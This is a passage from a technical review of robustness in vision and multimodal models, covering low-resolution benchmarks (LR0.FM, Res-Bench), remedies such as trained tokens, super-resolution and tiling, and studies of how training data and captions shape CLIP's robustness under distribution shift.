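Pathak and colleagues mostly compare encoders by retained accuracy, the ratio of accuracy on reduced images to accuracy on full-size ones. They call this relative robustness, a term that Taori and colleagues use for a different quantity. At 16 by 16 pixels, the EVA encoder's retained accuracy averages 38.0% over the 15 datasets. Dividing its average accuracy on reduced images (28.1%) by its average accuracy on full-size images (69.6%) gives 40.4% instead, because this method gives more weight to datasets on which its full-size accuracy is high.

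This ratio is misleading for models that were hardly better than guessing at full size. The ALBEF model trained on 4 million pairs identifies 2.7% of aircraft correctly at full size and 1.0% at 16 pixels, which is no better than guessing among the 100 classes. Yet its retained accuracy is 37%, about the same as the EVA encoder's average.

To correct for this, Pathak and colleagues multiply the ratio by a factor that is close to 0 when full-size accuracy is near chance and close to 1 otherwise:

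corrected retained accuracy = retained accuracy × (1 − exp(−200 × gap²))

The gap is full-size accuracy minus chance, both as fractions. For ALBEF on aircraft it is 0.027 − 0.010 = 0.017, so 200 × gap² is 0.058 and the factor is 0.056. The corrected score is about 2%. The factor rises quickly with the gap, reaching 0.39 at 5 percentage points, 0.86 at 10 and 0.99 at 15.

The number 200 is a compromise between 100 and 500, which would have given ALBEF corrected scores of about 1% and 5%. A bigger problem is that the factor depends only on full-size accuracy, so it ignores how close the model comes to chance on the reduced images. On EuroSAT, where guessing gives 10%, the same ALBEF model falls from 19.4% at full size to 7.7% on the reduced images. That is worse than guessing, but Pathak and colleagues still give it a corrected score of 33%. The ALBEF model trained on 14 million pairs scores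 17.4% at full size and 17.3% at 16 pixels, for a corrected score of 66%. Its accuracy rises to 20.7% at 128 pixels, so these differences are probably mostly noise.

A simpler correction would be to subtract chance from both accuracies before dividing. This would give ALBEF zero on aircraft and a negative score in the first EuroSAT case. It would not help in the second, where the model has very little accuracy above chance and keeps nearly all of it. Models this weak on a dataset are probably best left out of that dataset's comparison.

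### How the datasets are weighted

Pathak and colleagues identify another problem with a plain average over the datasets, which is that most of the datasets behave like ImageNet and outweigh the few that do not. Ranking the 66 encoders by their average retained accuracy at 16 pixels gives almost the same order as ranking them on ImageNet alone, with a rank correlation of 0.99. The correlation is 0.56 with the ranking on ImageNet-A and only 0.26 with the ranking on EuroSAT.

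Pathak and colleagues therefore use a weighted average of the corrected scores. An optimisation program searches for weights that make the overall ranking agree better with the rankings on a chosen group of datasets. It maximises

0.95 × (ImageNet + ImageNet-V2 + DTD) + ImageNet-A + EuroSAT

where each name stands for the rank correlation between the overall ranking and the ranking on that dataset, and DTD is the set of textures. The weighting raises the correlation for EuroSAT from 0.26 to 0.49 and for ImageNet-A from 0.56 to 0.68, while the average correlation over all 15 datasets drops slightly, from 0.89 to 0.87.

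Much of this weighting is arbitrary. Pathak and colleagues found the formula by trial, and one version of *LR0.FM* omits ImageNet from it. *LR0.FM* states that the weights lie between 0.1 and 1, but seven of the published weights are below 0.1. EuroSAT (1.00), ImageNet-A (0.97) and aircraft (0.82) make up 62% of the total, while ImageNet-R, Caltech101, food and human actions get 0.01 each. EuroSAT and aircraft are also the two datasets on which some models score close to chance. Pathak and colleagues derived the weights at 16 pixels and use them at every size, although at 64 and 128 pixels the weighted ranking agrees with the individual datasets no better than the plain average does.

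They acknowledge that the weighted score may not reflect true robustness and suits comparisons between models better, so they report the plain average beside it. The two can disagree about which model is better, as these scores for OpenAI's CLIP encoders show:

| CLIP encoder | Parameters (millions) | Retained at 32 pixels, plain average (%) | Retained at 16 pixels, plain average (%) | Weighted score at 16 pixels (%) |
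|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 102 | 32.8 | 10.0 | 17.2 |
| ResNet-50x64 | 623 | 44.2 | 12.1 | 14.1 |
| ViT-B/16 | 150 | 53.0 | 21.0 | 19.9 |
| ViT-L/14 | 428 | 63.4 | 25.7 | 18.2 |
| ViT-L/14@336px | 428 | 61.1 | 24.4 | 17.8 |

The larger encoder of each type retains more at 16 pixels by the plain average, but less by the weighted score. The weighted score moves ResNet-50 from last place in this table to fourth, ahead of a ResNet with six times as many parameters. The plain average is easier to interpret and deserves more trust where the two conflict.

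### Which encoders retain more

Larger models generally retain more accuracy, and transformers retain more than ResNets. *Robust Onion* (Pathak, Karuppasamy and colleagues, 2026) found the same in object detectors, which locate objects as well as name them. The ResNet version of a detector called GLEE kept 54% of its accuracy on pixelated images, while two versions with the same training but different image encoders kept 82% and 88%.

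This doesn't prove that size brings extra robustness, because larger models are usually more accurate on full-size images, and retained accuracy tends to rise with that accuracy even for models exactly on the line of Taori and colleagues. On the invented line used earlier to explain effective robustness, moving from 75% to 85% reference accuracy raises retained accuracy from 70% to 80% with no effective robustness. The detector study found a roughly linear relation between accuracy and retained accuracy, which suggests that much of the advantage of larger models comes from their higher full-size accuracy.

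Size also matters less than the training recipe in some comparisons. The EVA encoder in the first table and CLIP's ViT-B/16 both have about 150 million parameters, but at 16 pixels the EVA encoder retains 38.0% and the CLIP encoder 21.0%. CLIP's ViT-L/14, which is almost three times as large, retains 25.7%.

Pathak and colleagues conclude that the quality of the training data matters more than its quantity. SigLIP, with 10 billion pairs, and M2-Encoder, with 6 billion, do worse than several families trained on far less data. Models trained on DataComp-1B generally retain more than models trained on LAION-2B, which has at least 500 million more pairs. These results support the claim about quantity, and the detector study also found that training set size was only weakly related to robustness. But LR0.FM did not measure quality. "Quality" here means whatever makes DataComp-1B the better training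 set, and the paper acknowledges as a limitation that it does not analyze the training data in detail. One dataset might simply contain more small or blurry pictures than the other.

Encoders with a larger input size retain slightly less accuracy. ViT-L/14@336px retains less than ViT-L/14 at every reduced size, and Pathak and colleagues suggest that this is because the software has to enlarge the small images further. Part of the difference may come from dividing by accuracy on full-size photographs, which is usually higher for encoders with larger input. At 128 pixels, a full-size accuracy 1% higher in relative terms would account for the whole difference. At 16 pixels it would have to be 5% higher, so enlargement is a more plausible explanation there.

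The finding that fine-tuned models retain less is weaker. It rests on versions of ALBEF and BLIP fine-tuned on captioned photographs, whose retained accuracy is lower mainly on EuroSAT and aircraft. On aircraft, the ALBEF model pre-trained on 14 million pairs improves with fine-tuning on the COCO dataset, from 3.6% to 6.1% at full size and from 1.2% to 1.6% at 16 pixels. Its retained accuracy still falls from 34% to 27%, while the corrected version of that measure rises from 4% to 11%. Both scores at 16 pixels are close to guessing, so neither ratio means much. On EuroSAT, the comparison starts from the ALBEF model whose accuracy of about 17% barely changed at 16 pixels, so it would be hard for any fine-tuned version to retain as large a share.

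In object detection, fine-tuning on the same kind of images used in the test can help a model keep much more of its accuracy when the images are pixelated. RegionCLIP, a detector with a ResNet encoder, kept 35% of its accuracy on pixelated COCO images before fine-tuning on COCO and 55% after. FIBER-B, which uses a transformer, hardly changed. Fine-tuning CLIP on ImageNet often lowers its accuracy on drawings, but these results don't support a general rule about fine-tuning and small images.

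### Near misses and disturbed layers

Many of the errors on small images are understandable. Pathak and colleagues show an EVA encoder confusing a vulture with a bald eagle, a bubble with a balloon and a banana with an orange. They chose these examples by hand and do not report how often the wrong answer is close in meaning to the right one. The pet dataset provides some indirect evidence for the pattern. The EVA encoder's first answer is right for 52% of the 16-pixel images, and the right breed is among its top five answers for 85%. Five breeds picked at random from the 37 would include the right one 14% of the time. The encoder has lost the details it needs to choose the right breed, but it can still rule out most of the others.

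*LR0.FM* also compares the features inside the EVA encoder at different image sizes, layer by layer. The features of small and full-size images differ most in the early layers and are more alike in the deep layers, as expected if early layers respond to fine local patterns and later ones to larger shapes. *Robust Onion* reports a similar pattern in the image encoders of three transformer detectors.

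### Adding trained tokens to a frozen encoder

If an encoder's weights still contain most of the information it needs, a small correction might be enough. Pathak and colleagues designed one called LR-TK0. In a vision transformer, each patch of the picture becomes a token, a vector that the network updates in a series of blocks. LR-TK0 adds a separate trained vector to each patch token before the first block and after every block, so an encoder with 196 patches and 12 blocks needs 196 × 13 = 2,548 of them. These vectors increase the number of parameters by 1% to 4%, and the encoder's own weights do not change.

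The training works as follows:

1. An image generator makes about 30 pictures for each of 7,000 captions, or 210,000 pictures in all.
2. The software shrinks each picture to random sizes in three ranges: 16 to 32, 32 to 64 and 64 to 128 pixels.
3. The original encoder turns the full-size picture into a vector, which serves as the target.
4. The encoder with the added vectors processes both the full-size picture and the shrunken ones.
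5. Training adjusts only the added vectors, so that the outputs from step 4 match the target for the same picture and differ from the targets for other pictures. The loss function is the one that CLIP uses to match images with captions.

The method needs no class labels and none of the 15 test datasets. Including the full-size picture in step 4 discourages changes that would harm ordinary images. The table shows the resulting changes from the accuracies in the first table:

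| Change in average accuracy (points) | Full size | 128 | 64 | 32 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EVA-02-CLIP-B/16 | −0.6 | −0.5 | −0.4 | +0.6 | +3.2 |
| OpenCLIP ViT-B/16 | −0.6 | +0.1 | −0.2 | +0.1 | +2.6 |
| MetaCLIP ViT-B/16 | −1.5 | −1.2 | −0.3 | +4.0 | +6.8 |

The added vectors improve accuracy modestly. At 16 pixels, the EVA encoder rises from 28.1% to 31.3%, recovering about 8% of the accuracy it lost when the images were reduced. Only MetaCLIP gains much at 32 pixels, and it also loses the most accuracy at full size. Anyone who knows the size of the incoming images can avoid that loss by removing the added vectors for full-size images, which restores the original encoder exactly.

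The weighted score overstates the benefit. For OpenCLIP at 16 by 16 pixels, the score rises by 7.9 points, from 26.5% to 34.4%, while accuracy rises by 2.6 points.

Freezing the encoder matters more than the design of the tokens. When Pathak and colleagues trained some of the EVA encoder's own weights on the same pictures, its average retained accuracy at 16 pixels fell from 38.0% to 31.1%. Keeping the encoder frozen and adding LR-TK0's trained vectors raised it to 42.4%. But visual prompt tuning, an older method that adds 50 trained tokens to the patch tokens before the first block, did equally well at 16 pixels under the same training (42.6%). LR-TK0 had the better weighted score at 32 pixels and above. Most of the improvement at the smallest size therefore seems to come from the training signal.

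The early layers also matter less to the remedy than the comparison of features might suggest. When Pathak and colleagues added vectors throughout the network, average retained accuracy at 16 pixels was 42.4%. It was 41.4% when they added them only after block 5, 39.6% after block 8 and 38.4% after block 11. Skipping the first five blocks lost less than a quarter of the gain, so the middle of the network can apparently compensate for much of the disturbance in earlier layers.

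LR-TK0 also has an advantage over the original encoders because its training pictures go through the same kind of reduction as the test images. The benefit carries over to new subjects and datasets, but the benchmark does not show whether it would extend to other kinds of poor image, such as those from a cheap lens or a heavily compressed video.

### Super-resolution as a remedy

Another option is to restore the picture before classifying it. A super-resolution network learns from pairs of small and large images to fill in plausible detail when it enlarges a picture. Pathak and colleagues put several such networks in front of the EVA encoder without training them for the task:

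| Average accuracy of EVA-02-CLIP-B/16 (%) | 16 | 32 | 64 | 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary enlargement | 25.0 | 51.2 | 63.8 | 67.6 |
| BSRGAN | 8.8 | 26.9 | 49.4 | 61.9 |
| ESRGAN | 10.0 | 28.9 | 52.4 | 63.2 |
| SwinIR | 12.7 | 34.3 | 55.6 | 64.2 |
| AddSR | 15.0 | 35.2 | 52.3 | 58.7 |
| Inf-DiT | 20.9 | 48.0 | not tested | not tested |
| LR-TK0 | 28.4 | 52.0 | 63.6 | 67.3 |

(The scores for ordinary enlargement are lower than in the first table because this comparison prepared the images differently.)

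Every super-resolution network lowered accuracy at every size tested. At 16 pixels, their output often no longer looked like the original object. At 128 pixels, ordinary enlargement already gives 67.6% accuracy, so there is little detail left to restore, yet super-resolution still lowers accuracy by 3 to 9 points. The networks must therefore be altering the images in ways that disrupt the encoder, as well as failing to recover missing detail.

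In *Res-Bench*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) got the opposite result with multimodal language models. They chose 1,200 questions about images more than 1,344 pixels wide and high, and discarded any that two strong models could both answer without the picture. They then shrank each image to 12 sizes, from 112 to 1,344 pixels on the longer side, and tested eight models of the GPT-4o generation.

GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 42.3% at 112 pixels to 56.7% at 1,344. The effect of image size again depended on the task. In the lines Li and colleagues fitted, going from the smallest size to the largest added about 2 points for questions about a picture's overall content and about 46 points for reading text.

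Their conclusion that these models generally lack robustness to resolution needs some care, because their instability measure adds up the changes in accuracy between neighbouring sizes and so counts steady improvement as instability. MiniCPM-o-2.6 never gets worse as the images get larger, so its instability score of 0.222 is the difference between its best accuracy (58.5%) and its worst (36.3%).

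To test super-resolution, Li and colleagues used a network called DiffIR on images of 224 and 448 pixels. The scores before processing match those of Qwen2.5-VL, apparently the only model they tested this way.

| Accuracy (%) | Starting from 224 pixels | Starting from 448 pixels |
|---|---|---|
| Unprocessed | 44.5 | 53.2 |
| Blank padding, best size tried | 45.3 | 55.3 |
| Super-resolution to 448 pixels | 47.3 | not applicable |
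| Super-resolution to 896 pixels | 47.8 | 55.8 |
| Real photograph at 896 pixels | 59.8 | 59.8 |

Super-resolution helped here, but the results were still well below those from real photographs of the same size. One reason the outcome differs from LR0.FM's is that the network had far more pixels to work from. The smallest image in this test is as large as a full-size image in LR0.FM and has 196 times as many pixels as a 16-by-16 one.

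That cannot be the whole explanation, since super-resolution already hurt at 128 pixels in LR0.FM. The baselines also differ. LR0.FM compared super-resolution with ordinary enlargement to the same final size. Qwen2.5-VL processes images at their own size, so the unprocessed small image gives it fewer tokens, and super-resolution increases both the number of tokens and the apparent detail. Padding a 448-pixel image with blank pixels adds tokens but no information, and this alone raised accuracy by 2.1 points, most of the 2.6 gained from super-resolution. For 224-pixel images, padding helped much less, so restored detail probably did contribute. Li and colleagues did not report a test with ordinary enlargement, which would have separated the two effects.

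A small Qwen2.5-VL model fine-tuned on spatial reasoning questions with images of mixed sizes improved in overall accuracy from 48.6% to 50.8%, while its instability score barely changed, from 0.224 to 0.220. The largest gain, from 45.4% to 60.7%, was in the category closest to the training questions, so training on similar questions may explain this gain as much as the mixture of sizes does.

### Real cameras and small details

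Shrinking a good photograph by computer only approximates what a poor camera records. A real camera may add noise, motion blur and compression, and its subject may be very far away. LR0.FM includes a few real low-resolution pictures found through Google, with the EVA encoder's top five predictions for each, but there are too few to measure accuracy.

The detector study comes closer to real conditions. Pathak and colleagues note that matched pairs of good and poor photographs with detailed labels are nearly impossible to find, so they too analyse mostly synthetic distortions. But they also apply a version of the token method to pictures from cars (BDD-100K), faces in crowds and other scenes (WiderFace) and drone images (VisDrone). They report better robustness on all three, while training 96 times fewer parameters than full training does. These datasets mix distance with weather and other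 difficulties, so the results are evidence that the method is useful outside the laboratory, but not that it copes with low-resolution sensors in particular.

The same study found that detectors lost much less accuracy on objects at least 96 pixels wide and high than on those of 32 pixels or less. On ODinW-13, a group of 13 datasets in which only about 10% of objects are that small, models retained nearly twice as much accuracy as on COCO, where about 42% are. A detector that looks robust to pixelation on a test set of large, isolated objects can therefore still fail on a distant pedestrian.

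AI services can also lower the resolution of a sharp photograph. Vohra and Xu (2026), in *Know When to Zoom*, examined seven current multimodal models and found that several services shrink large photographs before the model receives them. A car 20 pixels wide in an 8,000-by-6,000 drone photograph reaches Claude about 6 pixels wide. Vohra and Xu printed random codes on plain backgrounds and measured the smallest letters that each model could read half the time. Claude Sonnet 5.5 needed letters 4.2 pixels high on a background 1,024 pixels wide and 12.0 pixels high on one 8,000 pixels wide. They also compared two of Claude's size limits, one of which keeps 1.74 times as many pixels per side as the other. On the largest background, the smallest readable letters differed by factors of 1.73 and 1.78 for two models, so the shrinking explains nearly all of that difference.

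Here the original file still contains the missing detail, so nothing has to guess at it. Vohra and Xu cut each photograph into up to nine overlapping tiles and sent them with a smaller overview. On 601 questions about small objects, accuracy rose by 11.1 to 14.5 points for the Claude and Gemini models. For GPT-6.1 Sol it rose from 50.7% to 83.7%, because OpenAI's default setting rejects very large photographs and tiling avoids this.

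Some models also give little warning that a detail has disappeared. In about half of the cases where a detail was lost, the Claude and Gemini models both said they could not tell. The Gemini models gave confident wrong answers in 43% to 48% of all lost-detail cases, compared with 5% to 9% for the Claude models.

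## Retraining CLIP on different data to find the source of its robustness

The LR0.FM results suggested that training data affects how well an encoder handles small images, but published encoders differ in too many ways for a comparison between them to isolate a cause. Natural shifts raise the same problem. CLIP differs from an ordinary ImageNet classifier in at least six ways that might explain its accuracy on drawings and oddly placed objects:

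- The amount of data, about 300 times as many images as in ImageNet.
- The kind of data. CLIP's images came from all over the web, while ImageNet's passed through one selection process.
- Captions as supervision. A caption can say more about a picture than a class label does.
- The contrastive objective, CLIP's task of matching images with their captions.
- Text prompts at test time, in place of a classifier trained on labels.
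- The absence of training on the target task.

Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) examined the first five in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, mostly by training new models. They concluded that the kind of training data explains nearly all of CLIP's robustness. Their experiments also provide some evidence on the sixth.

### The same photographs with captions or with labels

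ImageNet has class labels but no captions. However, the people who uploaded its Flickr photographs had written titles, descriptions and tags for them. Fang and colleagues used the web addresses in an older ImageNet release to recover this text for 463,622 of the training images, creating a dataset they called ImageNet-Captions. For example, one photograph labeled "payphone" is titled "A Phone Call at Night". The recovered text contains the class name for 94% of the images.

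Fang and colleagues used the same photographs to train one ResNet-50 image encoder on the captions with CLIP's method and another on the labels as an ordinary classifier. They also trained both kinds of model on smaller subsets of the photographs.

| Accuracy (%) | ImageNet | V2 | R | Sketch | ObjectNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Captions, all images | 31.5 | 24.0 | 10.9 | 2.7 | 9.1 |
| Captions, 60% of images | 23.0 | 17.6 | 8.0 | 1.6 | 6.6 |
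| Labels, 20% of images | 22.8 | 18.4 | 8.3 | 2.2 | 4.4 |
| Labels, all images | 48.7 | 40.0 | 21.6 | 10.8 | 15.8 |
| Labels written as captions, all images | 50.5 | 39.6 | 17.4 | 7.5 | 13.9 |

The two models trained on all the images are hard to compare because labels give much higher accuracy than captions. The second and third rows are a fairer comparison because their ImageNet accuracy is almost equal. In that pair, the caption model is slightly worse on three shifted sets and 2.2 points better on ObjectNet. The ObjectNet difference is about the same at other subset sizes, so it is probably real, but it is the only sign here of a benefit from captions. Scores on ImageNet-Sketch are only about 2%, so a benefit there would be hard to detect.

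For the last row, Fang and colleagues replaced each caption with a template sentence containing the label. This model was trained with CLIP's objective but with no more information than the classifier. It scored slightly higher than the classifier on ImageNet but lower on every shifted set, which is evidence that the objective is not a source of robustness.

To test whether captions improve robustness only when there are hundreds of millions of them, Fang and colleagues gave some models trained on captions the text encoder that OpenAI had already trained. Keeping that encoder fixed raised ImageNet accuracy from 31.5% to 38.3%, but accuracy under distribution shift rose only as much as the trend line for label-trained models predicts.

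The caption models' training data included ImageNet labels only in the template sentences. The models classified ImageNet's images zero-shot, as CLIP does, and were still not robust. Zero-shot classification is therefore not enough to make a model robust when its training photographs come from ImageNet.

### YFCC with almost no language

The second experiment starts from data that does produce robustness. CLIP models trained on YFCC-15M, whose captioned photographs come from Flickr, are above the line for ImageNet models. Fang and colleagues tried to get the same result without a text encoder:

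1. They took an image encoder that other researchers had trained on the YFCC photographs alone with SimCLR. This method makes altered copies of each photograph and trains the encoder to give copies of the same photograph similar vectors.
2. They searched the captions for ImageNet class names and kept the photographs whose captions matched exactly one class. This left 1.7 million photographs, or 11.4% of the set.
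3. They discarded the captions and fine-tuned the encoder as an ordinary classifier on the resulting labels.

This model scored 35.7% on ImageNet and averaged 18.8% under shift. CLIP, with the same type of encoder and all of the captions, scored 37.9% and 19.9%. At CLIP's ImageNet accuracy, a label-trained model from the ImageNet-Captions experiment would average only about 13% to 15% under shift, depending on whether the average includes ImageNet-A. Both YFCC models average well above that and are close to each other.

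The captions did contribute something, because step 3 would have had no labels without them. Fang and colleagues describe this contribution as indirect. Captions let developers train on a wide range of unlabelled web images, and the images produce the robustness.

The experiment also provides evidence about the sixth candidate cause. The SimCLR model was trained specifically to recognise ImageNet's classes, yet it stayed robust. Unlike a linear probe or a fine-tuned CLIP, it learned those classes from labelled YFCC photographs. Training on a target task therefore seems to reduce robustness because of the pictures used, not because the model learns a fixed list of classes.

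Fang and colleagues measure robustness using only ImageNet as the reference. When Shi and colleagues added a second reference, most of the YFCC models' effective robustness disappeared. To say that the training distribution causes the robustness is therefore partly to say that these models learned from something other than ImageNet.

### Prompts and other contrastive methods

Fang and colleagues also tried more than a hundred ways of writing the prompts for one trained CLIP model, including using synonyms for the class names and putting random words around them. Some prompts raised effective robustness, but only by lowering accuracy. Replacing the model's predictions with random ones on some images had the same effect.

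The invented line used earlier to explain effective robustness shows how this can happen. A model on that line with 75% accuracy on the reference set scores 52.5% on the shifted set. If the model instead guesses on half of the images, its scores drop to about 37.5% and 26.3%, because a guess among 1,000 classes is almost never right. The line predicts 18.1% on the shifted set for a model with 37.5% reference accuracy, so the model has gained about 8 points of effective robustness even though its accuracy fell on both sets.

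To test whether the contrastive objective explained CLIP's robustness, Fang and colleagues evaluated SimCLRv2, SwAV and other image-only contrastive methods trained on ImageNet. All had little or no effective robustness. MAE, which is not contrastive and learns by filling in hidden parts of a picture, did somewhat better, though still far worse than CLIP. They could not explain why MAE did better than the contrastive methods.

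### Why more of the same data is not enough

Fang and colleagues relied on the finding by Taori, Miller and their colleagues that more data of the same kind moves a model along the line but not off it, and did not run a new experiment on the amount of data. The label-trained models on ImageNet-Captions behave the same way. Training on all the images instead of 10% of them raised accuracy from 12.9% to 48.7% on ImageNet and from 5.0% to 21.6% on ImageNet-R, and the models stayed on a single curve.

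Nguyen, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Quality Not Quantity*, give a mathematical model of this. They consider a task with two classes, where each dataset has a direction in which its classes differ. A linear classifier learns the direction of its training data, with some random error. More data reduces the error but leaves the direction the same. For large datasets, the model gives

Φ⁻¹(shifted accuracy) = slope × Φ⁻¹(reference accuracy)

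slope = (r₂ × cos θ₂) / (r₁ × cos θ₁)

Here Φ⁻¹ is the probit from the first section, θ₁ and θ₂ are the angles between the training direction and the directions of the reference and shifted sets, and r₁ and r₂ measure how clearly the classes differ in each set. The number of training examples and a term for the training algorithm both cancel out of the slope.

In an invented example, the two test sets are equally clear and their directions are 60° apart. Source A has the same direction as the reference set, so its slope is cos 60° / cos 0° = 0.50. A classifier trained on A that scores 84% on the reference set scores 69% on the shifted one. If more data from A raises the classifier's reference accuracy to 98%, its shifted accuracy rises to 84%, and both points are on the same line. Source B's direction is 20° from the reference set's and 40° from the shifted set's, so its slope is cos 40°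 / cos 20° = 0.82. A classifier trained on B with the same 84% reference accuracy scores 79% on the shifted set. In this model, only a change in the kind of data can improve the slope.

### Six sources of image-caption pairs

Fang and colleagues compared only two kinds of data and never measured diversity, although they attribute CLIP's robustness to a "more diverse" training distribution. Nguyen and colleagues compared six sources by training CLIP with a ResNet-50 encoder on each.

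| Source | Pairs (millions) | Origin | Shifted sets where it did best |
|---|---|---|---|
| YFCC | 15 | Flickr | |
| LAION | 15 | web pages in the Common Crawl archive | ImageNet-R |
| Conceptual Captions | 12 | web pages | ImageNet-R |
| RedCaps | 12 | 350 hand-picked Reddit forums | ObjectNet |
| Shutterstock | 15 | a stock image site | ImageNet-Sketch, ImageNet-R |
| WIT | 5 | Wikipedia | |

On ImageNet-V2, all six sources gave nearly the same line. On the other sets they differed considerably, and no source was best everywhere. On ImageNet-R, the three sources in the table were far ahead of the rest. Wikipedia's careful editing did not make WIT more robust than sources with little filtering. Each source may do well on a particular set because it contains more pictures of that kind, though Nguyen and colleagues did not test this explanation. For instance, stock image sites sell many illustrations,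 and people on Reddit post photographs of things in their homes. The later LAION-Natural study tests this explanation for drawings and paintings.

Nguyen and colleagues found that mixing data sources gave intermediate robustness rather than combining the strengths of each. Models trained on 7.5 million pairs from YFCC and 7.5 million from LAION fell between the YFCC line and the LAION line, and using all 30 million pairs gave the same intermediate line. Changing the proportions moved the line gradually from one source's line to the other's. Other combinations of sources showed the same pattern.

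The mathematical model also predicts that, for each shift, adding the weaker source dilutes the stronger one. In the model, a classifier trained on two datasets learns a weighted average of their directions. In the invented example, a classifier trained on an equal mixture of A and B learns a direction 10° from the reference direction. Its slope is cos 50° / cos 10° = 0.65, between the slopes of 0.50 and 0.82 for the two datasets separately, so at 84% accuracy on the reference set it scores 74% on the shifted set.

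A linear classifier has only one direction, so it has to compromise between photographs and sketches, but a large neural network could in principle learn to treat them differently. The mathematics does not rule this out, so the measurements on real CLIP models are the stronger evidence for dilution. In those measurements, averaging the outputs of a YFCC model and a LAION model also gave a point on the line for models trained on the mixture. Developers can therefore estimate the effect of adding a source without training a new model from scratch.

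Dilution refers to robustness on one shift at a time. The best source differs from shift to shift, so a mixture may still be sensible for someone who does not know which shift to expect. Nguyen and colleagues recommend testing each source separately and taking more data from the better ones.

They also prove, for a simple linear classifier, that filtering a noisy dataset with a robust model makes models trained on the filtered data more robust. LAION's creators filtered their data in a similar way, using CLIP to discard pairs whose image and text vectors had a cosine similarity below 0.3. It has not yet been shown whether the proof's conditions hold for LAION.

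### The case for captions

*Understanding the Robustness of Multi-modal Contrastive Learning to Distribution Shift* (Xue, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) argues, contrary to Fang and colleagues, that captions and the contrastive objective both contribute to CLIP's robustness. Suppose most photographs of cows show them on grass. A classifier trained on labels only has to find something the "cow" pictures have in common, so it can rely on grass, which is simpler and more uniform than cows. CLIP also has to match each cow picture with its own caption instead of another cow's. If the captions describe the animals, it has to learn what cows look like and how they vary.

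They prove this for a simple case. Each picture has a core feature (the cow), which varies a lot, and a background feature, which varies little and nearly always agrees with the class in training. The background is random in the test data. Training on labels gives at most 67% accuracy on the test data overall, and at most 33% on pictures with a misleading background, where guessing would give 50%. The contrastive method gives at least 81% overall and at least 69% on the misleading pictures. No method could exceed 85% overall.

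The difference comes from how the contrastive model scores a picture against a class prompt. With v for the variance of the core feature and p for the share of training pictures whose background agrees with the class, the score is approximately

(1 + v) × core + (2p − 1) × background

for one class and the negative of this for the other. When v is 1 and p is close to 1, the core feature counts twice as much as the background. If the captions say "cow" and nothing about the animal's appearance, the v disappears from the formula, the two features count equally, and accuracy on the misleading pictures falls to 50%.

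A second mechanism works across classes. Trees in the "tree" pictures may all have green leaves, while some of the "wolf" pictures have bare trees in the background. The model learns that trees need not be green if the captions mention the bare trees, but not if those pictures are only labeled "wolf".

Xue and colleagues' experiments on real images are weaker than their theory. For the main comparison, they trained a small network on top of frozen, pretrained encoders. When accuracy under shift was plotted against reference accuracy, the contrastive models were above the label-trained ones, but they had lower reference accuracy and about the same accuracy under shift. Xue and colleagues expect the advantage to grow with more data. Replacing the captions with plain labels did reduce robustness, as the theory predicts.

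The two positions are closer than they seem. Xue and colleagues claim a benefit only for captions that describe the picture, and a title such as "A Phone Call at Night" doesn't describe what the phone looks like. Their theory therefore gives little reason to expect a benefit from the text in ImageNet-Captions. Fang and colleagues have good evidence that ordinary Flickr text adds little robustness, but not that more descriptive captions would add little.

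Feuer, Joshi and Hegde (2022), in *Caption supervision enables robust learners*, found that whether CLIP is more robust than an ordinary classifier depends on the training dataset. They trained ordinary classifiers on images labelled by searching the captions for class names. These classifiers were sometimes more robust than CLIP models when trained on LAION or Conceptual Captions data, but always less robust when trained on YFCC. Caption richness does not obviously explain the difference, since YFCC's captions looked at least as good as LAION's on measures such as length and variety of words.

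They also built training sets for 100 ImageNet classes, on which both methods can reach reasonable accuracy. Each cell in this table gives accuracy on ImageNet's validation images, then average accuracy on ImageNet-V2, R, Sketch and A.

| Training images | Caption-trained (%) | Label-trained (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, 124,000 | 57.4 / 21.7 | 80.1 / 33.3 |
| The same, plus YFCC images | 63.7 / 25.4 | 77.3 / 36.1 |
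| The same, plus LAION images | 58.3 / 31.7 | 81.1 / 43.8 |
| The same, plus LAION and OpenImages | 53.0 / 29.6 | 83.3 / 54.6 |

Adding LAION images raises the label-trained model's accuracy under shift by 10.5 points while its reference accuracy barely changes. YFCC images help much less. The caption-trained models show the same difference between the two sources. This supports Fang and colleagues' view that the data is important, although Feuer and colleagues emphasise the choice of training objective. Labels work far better than captions on datasets this small, provided enough of the labels are correct. Classifiers trained only on the YFCC or LAION images, with labels from text matching, learned nothing.

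Feuer and colleagues report another result in favour of captions. When they removed every word except the class names and the words of the prompt, the first caption-trained model's accuracy fell from 57.4% to 47.6% on the reference set and from 21.7% to 17.7% under shift. The share of accuracy it kept under shift hardly changed, from 37.8% to 37.2%. The extra words seem to have improved the model's object recognition in general, with little separate effect on robustness.

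*When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?* (2025) compares CLIP with label-trained classifiers on the same mixtures of photographs, paintings, sketches and other styles. CLIP was slightly more robust in most of the comparison, but the classifiers sometimes matched it when the training data left out a style completely. Both kinds of model became more robust as the number of styles in training grew. This is consistent with the dilution that Nguyen and colleagues found, because a new style can add something the other data lacks, while a second web source may mostly add more of what is already there.

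### Models that learn from images alone

If captions were necessary for robustness, models trained only on images should lack it. An early comparison in *A Meta-Analysis of Distributionally Robust Models* (2022) fits this prediction but is confounded. It lists SEER, trained on a billion images without captions, beside BASIC, trained on 6.6 billion image-caption pairs. Both score about 86% on ImageNet, but under natural distribution shifts SEER keeps 68% of its accuracy and BASIC keeps 97%. This gap can't be attributed to captions alone, because the two models were trained on different data and an image-only model can't classify zero-shot, so it needs a classifier trained on labels. Training that classifier on ImageNet can by itself remove much of a model's robustness.

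DINOv3 is better evidence because it nearly matched SigLIP 2 and Perception Encoder, which were trained with captions, on linear probes that evaluate all the encoders the same way. An encoder can evidently become robust without learning from captions. However, DINOv3 was trained on different images from the other two, so comparing their scores does not measure how much captions would add.

*Data or Language Supervision* (2025) removes that difference on a smaller scale by training CLIP and DINO from scratch on the same images with matching settings. The two models were comparably robust. Captions helped with fine-grained recognition, where CLIP led by 9.3 points. This agrees with Fang and colleagues. Captions improve what a model can recognise, but the images largely determine how well that carries over to other kinds of picture.

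### What differs inside robust encoders

Crabbé and colleagues looked for traces of the same distinction inside the encoders. In many robust CLIP encoders, they found a few very large vector components, which they call outlier features. They found none in the CLIP models that Fang and colleagues had trained on ImageNet-Captions, which learned from captions but are not robust.

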